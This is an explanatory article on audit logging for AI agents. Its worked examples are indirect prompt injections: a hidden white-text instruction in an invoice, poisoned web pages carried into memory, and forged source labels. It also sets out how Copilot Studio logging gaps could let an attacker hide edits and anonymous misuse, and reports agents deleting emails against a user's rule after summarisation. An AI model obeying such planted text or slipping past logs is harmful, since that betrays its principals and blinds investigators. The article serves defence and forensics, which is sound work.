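# Audit logs and tamper-evident records of adversarial inputs to AI agents

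## What an agent's audit record is, and what it must capture about an attack

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. An audit record is an entry that an organisation keeps so that someone outside the development team, such as a security investigator or a court, can later establish what an agent did and what led to it. Ordinary computer logs are poor audit records for agents, mainly because they leave out the text that led the agent to act.

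*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) made an early case for keeping such records, so that regulators and others could see who uses agents, where, how and why. It proposed activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs of an agent. It also proposed real-time monitoring, but that works only on behaviour someone can recognise as it happens, whereas a log lets an investigator examine behaviour afterwards. The paper covered risks well beyond attacks, including overreliance on agents and agents affecting one another. It left open how detailed a log should be, which matters a lot for attacks.

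### A hidden instruction in an invoice

Suppose a firm gives an office agent access to its accounts mailbox, its shared drive and outgoing email. A clerk asks the agent to enter the week's supplier invoices in the ledger. One invoice is a PDF from a real supplier, but an attacker has broken into the supplier's email account and altered the file. The attacker has added an instruction, in white type on the white page, to forward the files in the payroll folder to a certain address, supposedly for reconciliation. A clerk who opened the PDF wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent would read it because it works from the extracted text, which doesn't preserve the color of the type.

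The clerk and the firm are the agent's principals, the people and organisations it acts for and reports to. The white line is an adversarial input, content written to make an agent act against its principals' wishes. The attack is an indirect prompt injection because the line was inside material the agent was reading for its task. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text. The example is invented, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes nearly the same attack with an email from an unknown sender.

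The harness sits between the model and the mailbox. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between one model call and the next. This code assembles the model's input, runs the model's tool calls, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes the agent's memory. The invoice text and the outgoing email both pass through the harness, so it is the obvious place to write records.

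### What an investigator would ask

A week later, the payroll files are found somewhere they shouldn't be. An investigator will have roughly four questions, each of which requires a different kind of record.

| Question | Kind of record | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| What text arrived, and from where? | The content as the model received it, with its provenance: source, time and the tool that fetched it | The extracted text, white line included; the sender's address; the mailbox call that returned it |
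| What did the agent make of it? | The chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts), plans and memory entries | Reasoning that treats the line as a supplier's request, or as suspicious |
| What did it do or withhold? | Tool calls with arguments, results and the permission in force; refusals | The opening of the payroll folder and the email with attachments, or a note that the agent declined |
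| Who was told, and what did they decide? | Escalations: the alert, its recipient, the time and the decision | A warning to the clerk, and the clerk's answer |

An audit record needs more than a link to the invoice, since anyone with access to the mailbox can delete the message. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent needs. It recommends storing the agent's full context, meaning all the text available to the model, because manipulated context may exist only briefly and leave nothing behind. It also recommends recording what the agent read as well as what it changed. If the firm's mail filter had stopped the outgoing message, a record of the agent opening the payroll folder would still show an investigator how far the attack got.

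The second question matters because different answers call for different fixes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. We can tell from the public advisories that the harness failed to filter the email and that the model complied, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, none of which the advisories contain.

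An audit record can easily miss a refusal. If the agent ignores the white line and enters the invoice, it makes no unusual tool call. A log of its actions then looks the same as it would without an attack, even though the attacker still controls the supplier's account.

Existing records are poor at showing who was told. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing logs of agent runs through a policy checker and found that the logs rarely included human approvals and never included timestamps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes storing the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw. The wording of that prompt could decide the invoice case, because a clerk who approved "send reconciliation files to supplier" had no way of knowing that the files were payroll. A warning that nobody answered needs its own entry, because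 an approval field doesn't capture it.

An article in Infosecurity Magazine adds two items, the agent's identity and the permissions it held when it acted. It also suggests a simple test, which is to pick one consequential action that a production agent took last week and try to explain it from existing records.

### Traces, transcripts and audit records

Most deployments keep some record, often a debugging trace, which is a timed list of model calls and tool calls that developers collect to find faults and slow steps. Developers choose what goes into it, can change or delete it, and are usually the only people who rely on it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a widely used tracing standard, lists the number of tokens (word fragments) in the model's input as a recommended field but marks the input messages themselves as "Opt-In". A firm that kept only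 the recommended fields would know how long the invoice text was but would have no copy of the white line.

A transcript is the running record of one agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. The harness writes it, and it comes much closer to what the investigator wants. But the agent and its users rely on the transcript for their work, and the harness cuts it when that work requires. If a run goes wrong and the harness rolls back to an earlier point, it removes the abandoned turns, which may be the ones in which the agent encountered the white line. Information is also lost when a harness replaces the original with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which automatic summarising preserved, on average, 17% of the constraints that users had set.

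Outsiders rely on an audit record, so the people and programs under investigation should not be able to alter it. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness appends every entry to a store that the agent cannot modify. The harness writes the entries because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) covers a single tool call and ties it to the session, the step of the agent's plan, the permission used and the version of the policy that allowed it. With entries like that, an investigator could find every call in Monday's session that used the permission to send mail after the agent's plan changed.

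Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

### Why the server log falls short

The firm's servers also kept logs that Monday. The file server's log shows that the agent's account opened the payroll folder, which it had permission to do. The mail server's log shows that the same account sent a message with attachments and that the message was delivered. Both entries are accurate, and neither looks suspicious.

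Security engineers call this a confused deputy. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* describes the typical form, in which an attacker with few privileges induces a more privileged component to make a request on the attacker's behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data. The server checks which account sent the request, and the agent's account did send it, so the check passes. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) makes the related point that HTTP 200, the code a web server returns for success, is no evidence that an agent acted correctly.

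A more detailed log of the machine would not show whether an action was malicious, because that can depend on the request behind it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a write to the file that schedules jobs on a Linux computer. In the paper's test attack, an agent writes a script and a schedule entry. An hour later the computer's own scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. Neither log records both the request and the connection, since the request is in the trace of the agent's software and the connection is in the system log. *AgentSight* (2025) had already described this split.

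*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) shows that part of the difficulty is logical. If the clerk had also asked the agent for a summary of payroll costs that same Monday, the log would show the agent opening the payroll folder, but not whether it did so for the summary or for the invoices. If no field in the log depends on which task an action served, reassigning actions between the two tasks leaves the log unchanged, so analysis can't recover the right assignment and someone has to record it at the time.

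Mishra and Sharad therefore attach an identifier for the delegated task to each action. This would usefully link the stray email to the invoice job, but an injected action still runs under the clerk's authority, and they say plainly that their scheme does not distinguish manipulation from intent. To trace the email back to the white line, the investigator needs lineage, the chain of links from a piece of content to everything later derived from it, including memories and actions.

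Shah and Kathrotia measured what this adds. They planted a fault in 120 of 240 multi-step runs, then tried to trace each fault to the step where it began, using different kinds of log. With a log of tool calls alone, they found the exact step in 16.7% of the faulty runs. With records of everything that crossed between the model's context, its memory and the outside world, they found it in 98.3%, but that fell to 48.3% when they removed the lineage fields. The gap between tool logs and full records may be overstated, because the same two people designed the faults and the record format, and several of the faults, such as a user's constraint that vanished in a summary, happen where a tool log has no entries. The drop after removing lineage is more informative, since the faults and the rest of the format stayed the same.

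### Integrity, completeness and truthfulness

A log that has integrity can still mislead if it lacks completeness or truthfulness. Integrity means that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it. Completeness means that every event that should have an entry has one, and truthfulness means that each entry was correct when written.

If someone at the firm edits the recipient's address in Monday's entry, the log loses its integrity. A cryptographic hash chain exposes the edit because each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before it. But if the agent sent the files through a command-line program that the harness does not monitor, the log is incomplete: it has no entry for the transfer, even though every existing entry is intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their logging system, which protects the events it receives but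 does not guarantee that it receives all of them. Pustozerova and colleagues list the completeness of incident reports as an open research question.

Suppose the hidden text in the invoice also includes the words "source: internal finance team", laid out like a system label. If the logger copies the source from the document, the entry will be false, and the hash chain will preserve it. In the replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to take the source from the tool call that the harness had issued and ignore any source information in the returned text.

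Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful to the reasoning that produced its action. So even if a log proves that the model wrote a certain chain of thought before it sent the email, it cannot establish that the chain of thought explains why the model sent it.

### Who might falsify the record

The attacker who doctored the invoice has no access to the firm's log and can act only through what the agent reads. The attacker can still forge source labels, flood the log with junk events, or insert instructions that steer the agent onto a channel nobody logs. Shah and Kathrotia offer a defense against forged labels but concede that the other two problems remain unsolved.

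An agent with a command line on the machine that holds its audit log can edit the log, and a successful prompt injection gives the attacker the same access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

The operator, in this case the firm, could also alter the log, since it owns the servers and may not want anyone to learn that a clerk clicked through a warning. Shah and Kathrotia treat an operator who can rewrite the store as out of scope. Bindschaedler and colleagues start from that possibility, and they criticise existing tracing tools for assuming a cooperative operator who both produces the log and reads it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes deployers, the organisations that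 run agents, responsible for protecting logs and making them tamper-evident. This is a sensible defence against outsiders and the agent, but it offers little protection against the deployer unless someone else holds a copy of the log, or at least a fingerprint of it.

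## Microsoft 365 Copilot: attack flags in a production audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and firms can add their own agents to it. Microsoft's software writes the audit log, so firms that use Copilot depend on Microsoft to record every event, and on at least two occasions Microsoft failed to do so. Unlike ordinary logs, the Copilot log includes a verdict on whether a prompt or file contained an attack.

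### The fields of a Copilot record

Microsoft publishes a list of the common fields. One record typically covers a prompt and its response. Suppose the firm with the doctored invoice had built its agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, and the whole job fitted into one record. The record would look roughly like this:

| Field | What it holds | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
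| UserId, CreationTime, ClientIP | The user, the time and the network address | The clerk's account, Monday morning, the office's address |
| AgentId, AgentName, AgentVersion | The agent and its version | The invoice agent, in the version that was live on Monday |
| AppHost, ThreadId | The program and the conversation | Outlook, and an identifier |
| Messages | An identifier for each message, marked as prompt or response | Two entries, for the clerk's request and the agent's reply |
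| JailbreakDetected, on each message | Whether the prompt was a jailbreak attempt | False for the clerk's request |
| AccessedResources | Each item's name, location, type and sensitivity label, with the action and whether it succeeded | The invoice, the ledger and the payroll files |
| XPIADetected, on each resource | Whether the item contained a detected injection | True for the invoice, if the detector worked |
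| PolicyDetails, on each resource | Any policy that blocked or restricted access | Empty, since the agent was allowed to open the payroll folder |

The user, time and address fields appear in two sample records from December 2023 in Microsoft's *Copilot 交互事件概述*, a Chinese-language overview of Copilot's audit events.

Of the two flags, only XPIA could mark this attack. XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for an indirect prompt injection, and the flag applies to the file. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its rules, and the clerk's request was innocent, so a security team that searched only for jailbreaks would miss this attack.

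The name of the XPIADetected flag is easy to misread. The detection rule in Zulliger's *Microsoft Copilot Access To External Resources XPIA* describes it as a sign that Copilot used resources outside its own environment. An analyst who believed this might well dismiss a flag on a supplier's invoice, since those always come from outside.

Both flags are true-or-false values. The published fields include no score, no copy of the suspicious passage and no version number for the classifier, the program that labels text as an attack or harmless. KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a shared query for finding jailbreak attempts, identifies the classifier behind JailbreakDetected as Microsoft's Prompt Shield. If Microsoft retrains it, identical flags from different months may reflect different standards, and an investigator could not tell this from the documented fields.

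A missing flag is also different from a flag set to false. The older schema in Microsoft's Chinese overview has no attack flags, so a search for "true" skips records from when Copilot didn't log the verdict, just as it skips files that the classifier cleared.

The list of resources is probably the most useful part of the record for the invoice case. It would show that the agent opened payroll files as well as the invoice, though the job didn't require them, and a sensitivity label could show that the payroll files were confidential. But the documented properties of a resource don't include a time, so the investigator couldn't tell from the list whether the agent read the invoice before it went to the payroll folder, as the attack explanation requires. The record also has no field linking the white line to the outgoing email, so that link would have to come from lineage.

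An investigator who wants to find every file involved in a Copilot interaction has to check both the list of accessed resources and Contexts, a field for what the user had open at the time. In one of Microsoft's sample records, a user works with Copilot inside a Word document, but the list of accessed resources is empty and the document appears only under Contexts.

The agent's version matters because someone at the firm may have changed its instructions or tools since Monday. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which field records the version. The main schema defines AgentId as the agent's unique identifier and has a separate field for the version. Microsoft's column list for Sentinel, the product many security teams use to search these records, describes AgentId as the version number and has no separate version column. A firm should check a few of its own records before writing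 a search that relies on either definition.

The record contains part of the answer to the first of the four questions in the invoice case, and much of the answer to the third. It identifies the file that arrived and the files the agent opened. It has no common field for the agent's reasoning, a warning to the clerk, or the clerk's reply.

### The text is in another system

The record also omits the white line, the clerk's request and the agent's reply. Messages have identifiers but no text. Microsoft notes that their Size property is not in use, so an investigator can't even learn how long a prompt was.

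Omitting the full text protects privacy. Many people and programs at a large firm read the security log, and employees ask Copilot about salaries, illnesses and disputes with their managers. Copilot's replies can be sensitive too. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that Copilot inherits the user's access to all Microsoft 365 content, and can expose financial records or personal information if permissions are too broad. A log with the full text would copy this sensitive information to a place with looser access rules. Microsoft's schema tags even the file names and site addresses in the metadata as personal information.

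Investigators need extra time to retrieve the text of prompts and responses. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) lists the lack of this text under "Known Gaps" and sends readers to Activity Explorer, a separate tool that shows it only to people with the right permissions. Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts* describes another route, through eDiscovery, Microsoft's system for collecting material for lawsuits and investigations. The investigator opens a case, adds the users or dates of interest, searches for Copilot interactions, exports the results and downloads them with a special tool. Software can also fetch the text, but Microsoft requires an administrator to approve the permission, which covers every Copilot interaction in the organisation.

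The investigator still has only the clerk's request and the agent's reply. The white line was in the invoice, and the audit record gives only the invoice's identifier and location. If the invoice is gone, the investigator can see that an attack was flagged but can't read the attack itself. The two systems may also keep their data for different periods, so half of the evidence could expire before the rest.

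Fuller records would also carry a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) relays a concern from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files for a user, an opponent in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant. Copilot may open a file only briefly during a search, so the list can be long. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer a less detailed log than its security team does.

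### Microsoft's investigation playbook

In June 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Copilot with these records. The method has three steps, called scope, context and signal (Microsoft, 2026). The investigator first establishes who used Copilot, when, and through which service. They then check what Copilot opened, what data it may have exposed, and whether this fits the user's normal work. They review the attack flags and other alerts last.

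In TechInformed's account, investigators following the playbook use the CopilotActivity table to build a timeline for a user and list the files, emails and calendar items that Copilot referred to. From that list they estimate the "blast radius", meaning how much the incident could have exposed, and check unusual items against the firm's data-classification records. According to the playbook, "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text", so investigators look for the text in eDiscovery or in DSPM for AI, the Microsoft product that contains Activity Explorer.

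In the invoice case, the firm knows that payroll files leaked, so the investigator would start by finding the records in which Copilot opened them. One is from the clerk's account on Monday, and its resource list includes a supplier's invoice. If that invoice is flagged, an injection probably led Copilot to open the payroll files. The investigator would then fetch the conversation from eDiscovery, see that the clerk never mentioned payroll, and check the invoice PDF for the line of white text.

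This order suits a firm that already knows about a leak. A firm that doesn't would have to start from the flags. The playbook defines a true value in JailbreakDetected as a signal of a potential jailbreak, not a confirmed attack. It also treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as unusual enough to check, but notes that heavy users, automated workflows and tests can all produce that many.

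The playbook uses other records for agents that a firm builds on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. One pattern is an alert that a model's response contained credentials (passwords or access keys), followed within an hour by someone listing keys or changing a deployment. Together, the two events suggest that an attacker used the exposed credentials. The firm should replace those credentials even if no second event turns up.

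The playbook also has searches for agents that can call external tools and for agents that don't require users to log in. An agent without a login weakens the first step of the method, because the record may not connect its activity to a named person. The workflow requires licences for four Microsoft security products and a senior administrator's permissions to set up, so a small firm might have the flags in its log but no practical way to work through them.

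### How many flags are false

The playbook's caution is justified because most files that Copilot opens contain no attack. Even a small rate of false alarms can therefore produce more flags than real attacks do.

In a hypothetical example, Copilot opens a million items a month at a large company, and 100 of them contain an injection. The classifier flags 90 of the injections and misses 10. The number of false flags depends on how often it flags harmless items.

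| False-alarm rate | False flags a month | True flags a month | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

In general, if p is the share of items that contain an attack, s the share of attacks that the classifier detects, and f the share of harmless items that it flags, then

share of flags that are true = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

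With attacks this rare, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.009% before half the flags are true. The share of true flags depends just as much on how common attacks are. If 1,000 of the million items contained an attack, the share in the middle row would rise from 8.3% to 47%, with no change to the classifier. A company rarely knows how common attacks are, so it can't work out how likely a flag is to be true from the classifier's test scores alone.

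The calculation also shows why it helps to look at context before signals. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and that in a fifth of the detected attacks the agent obeys and opens files unrelated to the user's request. Suppose also that only 1% of the false flags fall in interactions with an unrelated file. An analyst who looks only at flags accompanied by an unrelated file has 18 real attacks and about 10 false alarms, so 64% of these flags are real attacks. But the filter discards the other 72 detected attacks, in which the agent did nothing unusual. In the invoice case, the analyst would miss a supplier whose email account an attacker still controls.

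The 10 misses are harder to deal with. They sit among roughly 999,000 unflagged items, about one in 100,000, and look like the rest. If the classifier overlooked the white line, the record would show a clerk, an invoice and some payroll files, with no flag. Anyone reading it would assume that the clerk was working on two separate tasks. A company that later had a better classifier couldn't run it on the audit log, which doesn't contain the text. It would have to collect the original files again, and they might have changed by then.

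A detection rate of 90% would also be an average over the attacks in some test. An attacker can reword an injection until it gets through, so the missed attacks are likely to include those by the most careful attackers. Fortune (2025) reported that EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, bypassed the product's built-in protections. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and no customers were affected.

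OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises a later case, which the security company Varonis discovered and Microsoft patched in August 2026. A specially written link made Copilot run a prompt without the user's consent and could send the user's data to an attacker. The log's Messages field separates prompts from responses but has no property for a prompt's source. If Copilot logged the text from the link like any other prompt, the record would attribute the attacker's words to the victim.

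### The missing file names of 2025

When a classifier makes a mistake, the log still records the file, but in July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording which file it had opened. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes the case. A user could cause this deliberately by asking for the answer in a certain form. It could also happen by accident, and Korman first noticed it while trying to generate log entries to test a product. An employee about to join a competitor could have used it to read files unnoticed.

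Accounts differ on how much was missing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes access without any audit log entry, while heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros says more specifically that Copilot logged the interaction but left out the file's name. That omission is harder to detect than a missing entry, because a firm that compared its count of Copilot events with actual use would have found nothing wrong. An empty list isn't suspicious in itself either, as Microsoft's sample record from Word shows.

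When Copilot opens a file for a user, Microsoft 365 creates only the Copilot record, not the usual file-access event. Korman considers this correct because the user didn't open the file directly, but it means that a file name missing from the Copilot record was missing from every log. The text of the conversation might have helped identify the file, since a summary often makes its source obvious, but an investigator would have needed a reason to look up that conversation. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody altered the empty list after the software wrote it.

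Korman reported the defect on 4 July. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the defect. Microsoft later gave 17 August as the date of the full fix. Office 365 for IT Pros then repeated the test and found the file names in the record.

Microsoft rated the defect "important", one level below "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, a public identifier used to track vulnerabilities. It first explained that it issues CVEs "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and this fix reached customers automatically. Korman pointed out that Microsoft's published policy was different. According to heise, Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers had nothing to do. Microsoft then replied that "important" fell below the threshold. Korman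 accepts that this is consistent with the policy, but he disagrees with it. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

The argument about customer action makes much less sense for a flaw in a log than for one that lets an attacker in. Fixing a flaw that lets an attacker in closes the hole, but this fix corrected only records from August 2025 onwards and left the earlier ones unchanged. Customers needed to stop treating those earlier records as proof that nobody had opened a file. A hospital that relied on them to show who had seen a patient's data would have had no reason to look for other evidence. The affected period could be long, because Korman learned afterwards that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had described the problem publicly in August 2024.

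### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

Some events left no entry of any kind. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) covers changes to the agents themselves. In late August 2025 Datadog's researchers created a test agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain. Four kinds of change were missing:

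- changing how users log in to the agent
- changing the settings of App Insights, which can keep a detailed log of the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

Together these could hide an entire attack. Someone with permission to edit an agent could remove its login, turn off the detailed log, publish the agent and then question it anonymously from outside. Copilot creates its usual interaction record only for logged-in users, so the conversation would leave no record there either. The attacker could try repeated malicious prompts and no JailbreakDetected flag would be recorded, because there would be no message entry to attach it to.

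Microsoft rated this gap "important" as well, and by October 2025 Datadog had confirmed that all four events appeared. In November the events for changes to login and to App Insights, the two an attacker would most want to hide, were missing again. Microsoft said in December that another fix was on the way. In January one of the events appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog's article of 10 March still described both events as unreliable.

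A log can also lack an entry because the system did not yet record that kind of action. Microsoft (2025) announced that between late October and mid-November 2025 it would start recording what administrators do to Copilot agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, such as deploying or updating them. If an agent was deployed that September, an investigator cannot tell from a missing entry whether someone deployed it through the admin centre. To draw any conclusion from a missing entry, the investigator needs to know what the log covered on that date and whether the logging worked.

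Integrity checks can't show that a log is complete, because a hash chain remains valid when an event was never added to it. Korman and Datadog found the gaps by performing an action and then looking for its log entry. A firm can do the same on a schedule with a test account and a test agent. It has to repeat the test, since a firm that checked Copilot Studio only once, in October 2025, would have missed the problem when it returned in November. It also has to vary the requests. Copilot normally recorded the file name when Korman asked for a summary in the ordinary way, so a daily test with one standard request could have passed for the whole year in which the log was unreliable.

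## An audit design that follows injected text through an agent's memory

Copilot's audit record can list a doctored invoice and some payroll files in the same interaction, but it has no field that connects them. Memory makes the connection even harder to establish, because text an agent reads on Monday can affect what it does on Thursday, in a session that never opens the original page. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on web agents. An agent read one doctored product page, saved the page's instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed permission checks.

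Shah and Kathrotia of Google published a design in November 2026 for recording such connections as they form. The harness does the recording, so the model doesn't need to change.

### The eight transfers

An agent's information sits in four places. The working context is the model's current input, together with a cache on the model's server that avoids processing the same text twice. The session history is the transcript of one run. Persistent memory holds notes kept between runs. The environment is everything external that the agent can read or change, such as files and web pages. Shah and Kathrotia use "transfer" for any step in which the harness moves information between these places or rewrites it. They define eight kinds of transfer, and the harness writes a record at every transfer.

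| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Text or an image enters the context from outside | Its source, labels and fingerprint; the tool call that fetched it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories into the prompt | A fingerprint of each; why it admitted each memory; which rules have a software control behind them |
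| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older turns | Which identifiers and user rules survived; a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later runs | The text the note came from, with its labels; the writer; the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges or rewrites saved notes | The notes that went in; how much authority the result has; any notes it replaced or revoked |
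| Action | The agent calls a tool | The tool and its arguments; the lineage of the inputs; the approval, and how often the agent has used it |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript and memory, tied to the server's cache; effects that had already happened |
| Delegation | The agent hands part of the task to another agent | The task, its inputs and the permissions that went with it; the result that came back |

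The harness counts the uses of each approval because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can act on the same approval several times.

Every record gives the time, the session, the responsible principal and, as in any hash chain, a fingerprint of the previous record. It also lists the pieces of text that went into the transfer and the pieces that came out. Each piece has an identifier, a fingerprint, and labels for how trustworthy and how sensitive it is. If the agent saves a note based on a web page, the page's identifier appears as an output in the observation record and as an input in the memory-write record.

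These shared identifiers link the provenance of individual pieces of text into a lineage. An auditor can follow the links backwards from a suspicious action to its source, or forwards from a bad page to every note and action it affected. Few systems keep such links up to date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that 153 of 435 works deal with provenance, but most of those only log it. The survey found the least work on preserving provenance when software condenses or merges memories.

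### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the design with a chain of five failures, retold here with fictional details. Suppose the accounts agent from the invoice case has a persistent memory, and the clerk has told it never to change a supplier's bank details without asking her.

1. On Monday the agent checks delivery terms on a supplier's website. An attacker has added hidden text to the page, telling the agent to use a new bank account for this supplier.
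2. The page is long and fills up the context, so the harness summarises the earlier conversation. The summary omits the clerk's rule.
3. The agent saves a note to memory with the new account number.
4. On Thursday, in a new session, the clerk asks the agent to pay the outstanding invoices. The harness loads the note, and the agent changes the supplier's bank details.
5. Someone notices, and the harness restores the ledger to its earlier state. The model's server keeps the session's cache, which still contains the note.

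Researchers have measured several of these failures separately, though according to Shah and Kathrotia no benchmark yet combines the whole chain.

The best evidence for the lost rule in step 2 comes from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the harness summarised the conversation. Afterwards, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it had kept it (8%).

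A compaction record would let an auditor separate these two groups, which need different fixes. If the summary dropped the rule, the firm should change how the harness summarises. A better summary won't help if the agent deleted the emails even though the summary kept the rule. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

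The note in step 3 no longer records its source, so on Thursday an instruction from a web page looks just like one from the clerk. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They wrote pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source with no right to authorise the later action. They tested seven methods of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims gained authority that their source didn't have. The exception avoided this only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims.

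On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority. The agents saved only 26% of these claims, so roughly two-thirds of those they saved gained authority. When Zhan and colleagues stored an authority label with each memory, the rate of unauthorised actions in a full test fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

The incomplete rollback in step 5 is harder to see because the transcript looks clean. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had an application discard a piece of attacker-written text and then ask the model where to send a sensitive file. They sent identical requests with a stale cache and with a rebuilt one. The stale cache led the model to send the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the attacker's text, while the rebuilt cache never did. Three of the seven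 models were never affected. The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache after discarding the text. Caches that reuse only what is in the current request are safe.

### Walking back from the action

An auditor would start with Thursday's action record, which gives the tool, the new account number and the approval in force. It also lists the identifiers of the text that went into the call. One identifier leads to the context-assembly record, which shows that the harness loaded a saved memory. Monday's record of that memory identifies the agent as the writer and lists the text the memory came from.

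That text has its own observation record, which lists the supplier's web address, the time, the browser call that fetched the page, and a label marking the text as untrusted. A separate, protected store holds the page's full text, and the auditor can use the fingerprint in the record to check that the text hasn't changed. The harness has to keep Monday's transcript for as long as the note exists, because otherwise the trail would end in an identifier for a record that no longer exists.

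Two other records show why nothing stopped the attack and why the repair failed. Monday's compaction record shows that the clerk's rule was present before the summary and missing after it. The rollback record ties the restored files to the old cache identifier, whereas a complete rollback would have produced a new one. Some commercial model providers reveal nothing about the cache. With those providers, the harness can only record the cache state as unknown and resend the prompt in a way that avoids the cache.

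Signing each memory would not replace this trail, because a digital signature proves that the agent wrote the note but not whether it copied an attacker's instruction. In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), signatures alone stopped only one of three kinds of memory attack, and adding lineage stopped all three.

But it isn't obvious what should count as a link. The harness can record which text was in the context when the agent wrote its note, but not which parts the model used. If it links the note to everything in the context, the auditor gets a long list of possible sources, and one untrusted page makes a whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest several ways to limit this, such as summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or replacing old pages with placeholders and leaving them out of the summary.

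Ouyang and Hou instead estimate how strongly each source influenced a new memory, and count the link only if the estimate passes a threshold. This can fail when an agent rewrites a memory many times. In one of their simulations the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further rewriting, so the weight of link number K is

w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K − 1).

The fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the software would follow the attacker's text through four rewritings and lose it at the fifth. A threshold low enough to keep the fifth link also brings back some of the irrelevant sources.

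Missing links can also let leaks through. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents shared a memory, and the software had to record 75–90% of the lineage before it could block the leaks the researchers measured.

### Why the harness has to attach the source label

The harness has to attach the label because an attacker can both mislead the model and forge a label in the text, as with the invoice marked "source: internal finance team". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the replay study behind Shah and Kathrotia's advice on source labels, measured how well such a forgery works.

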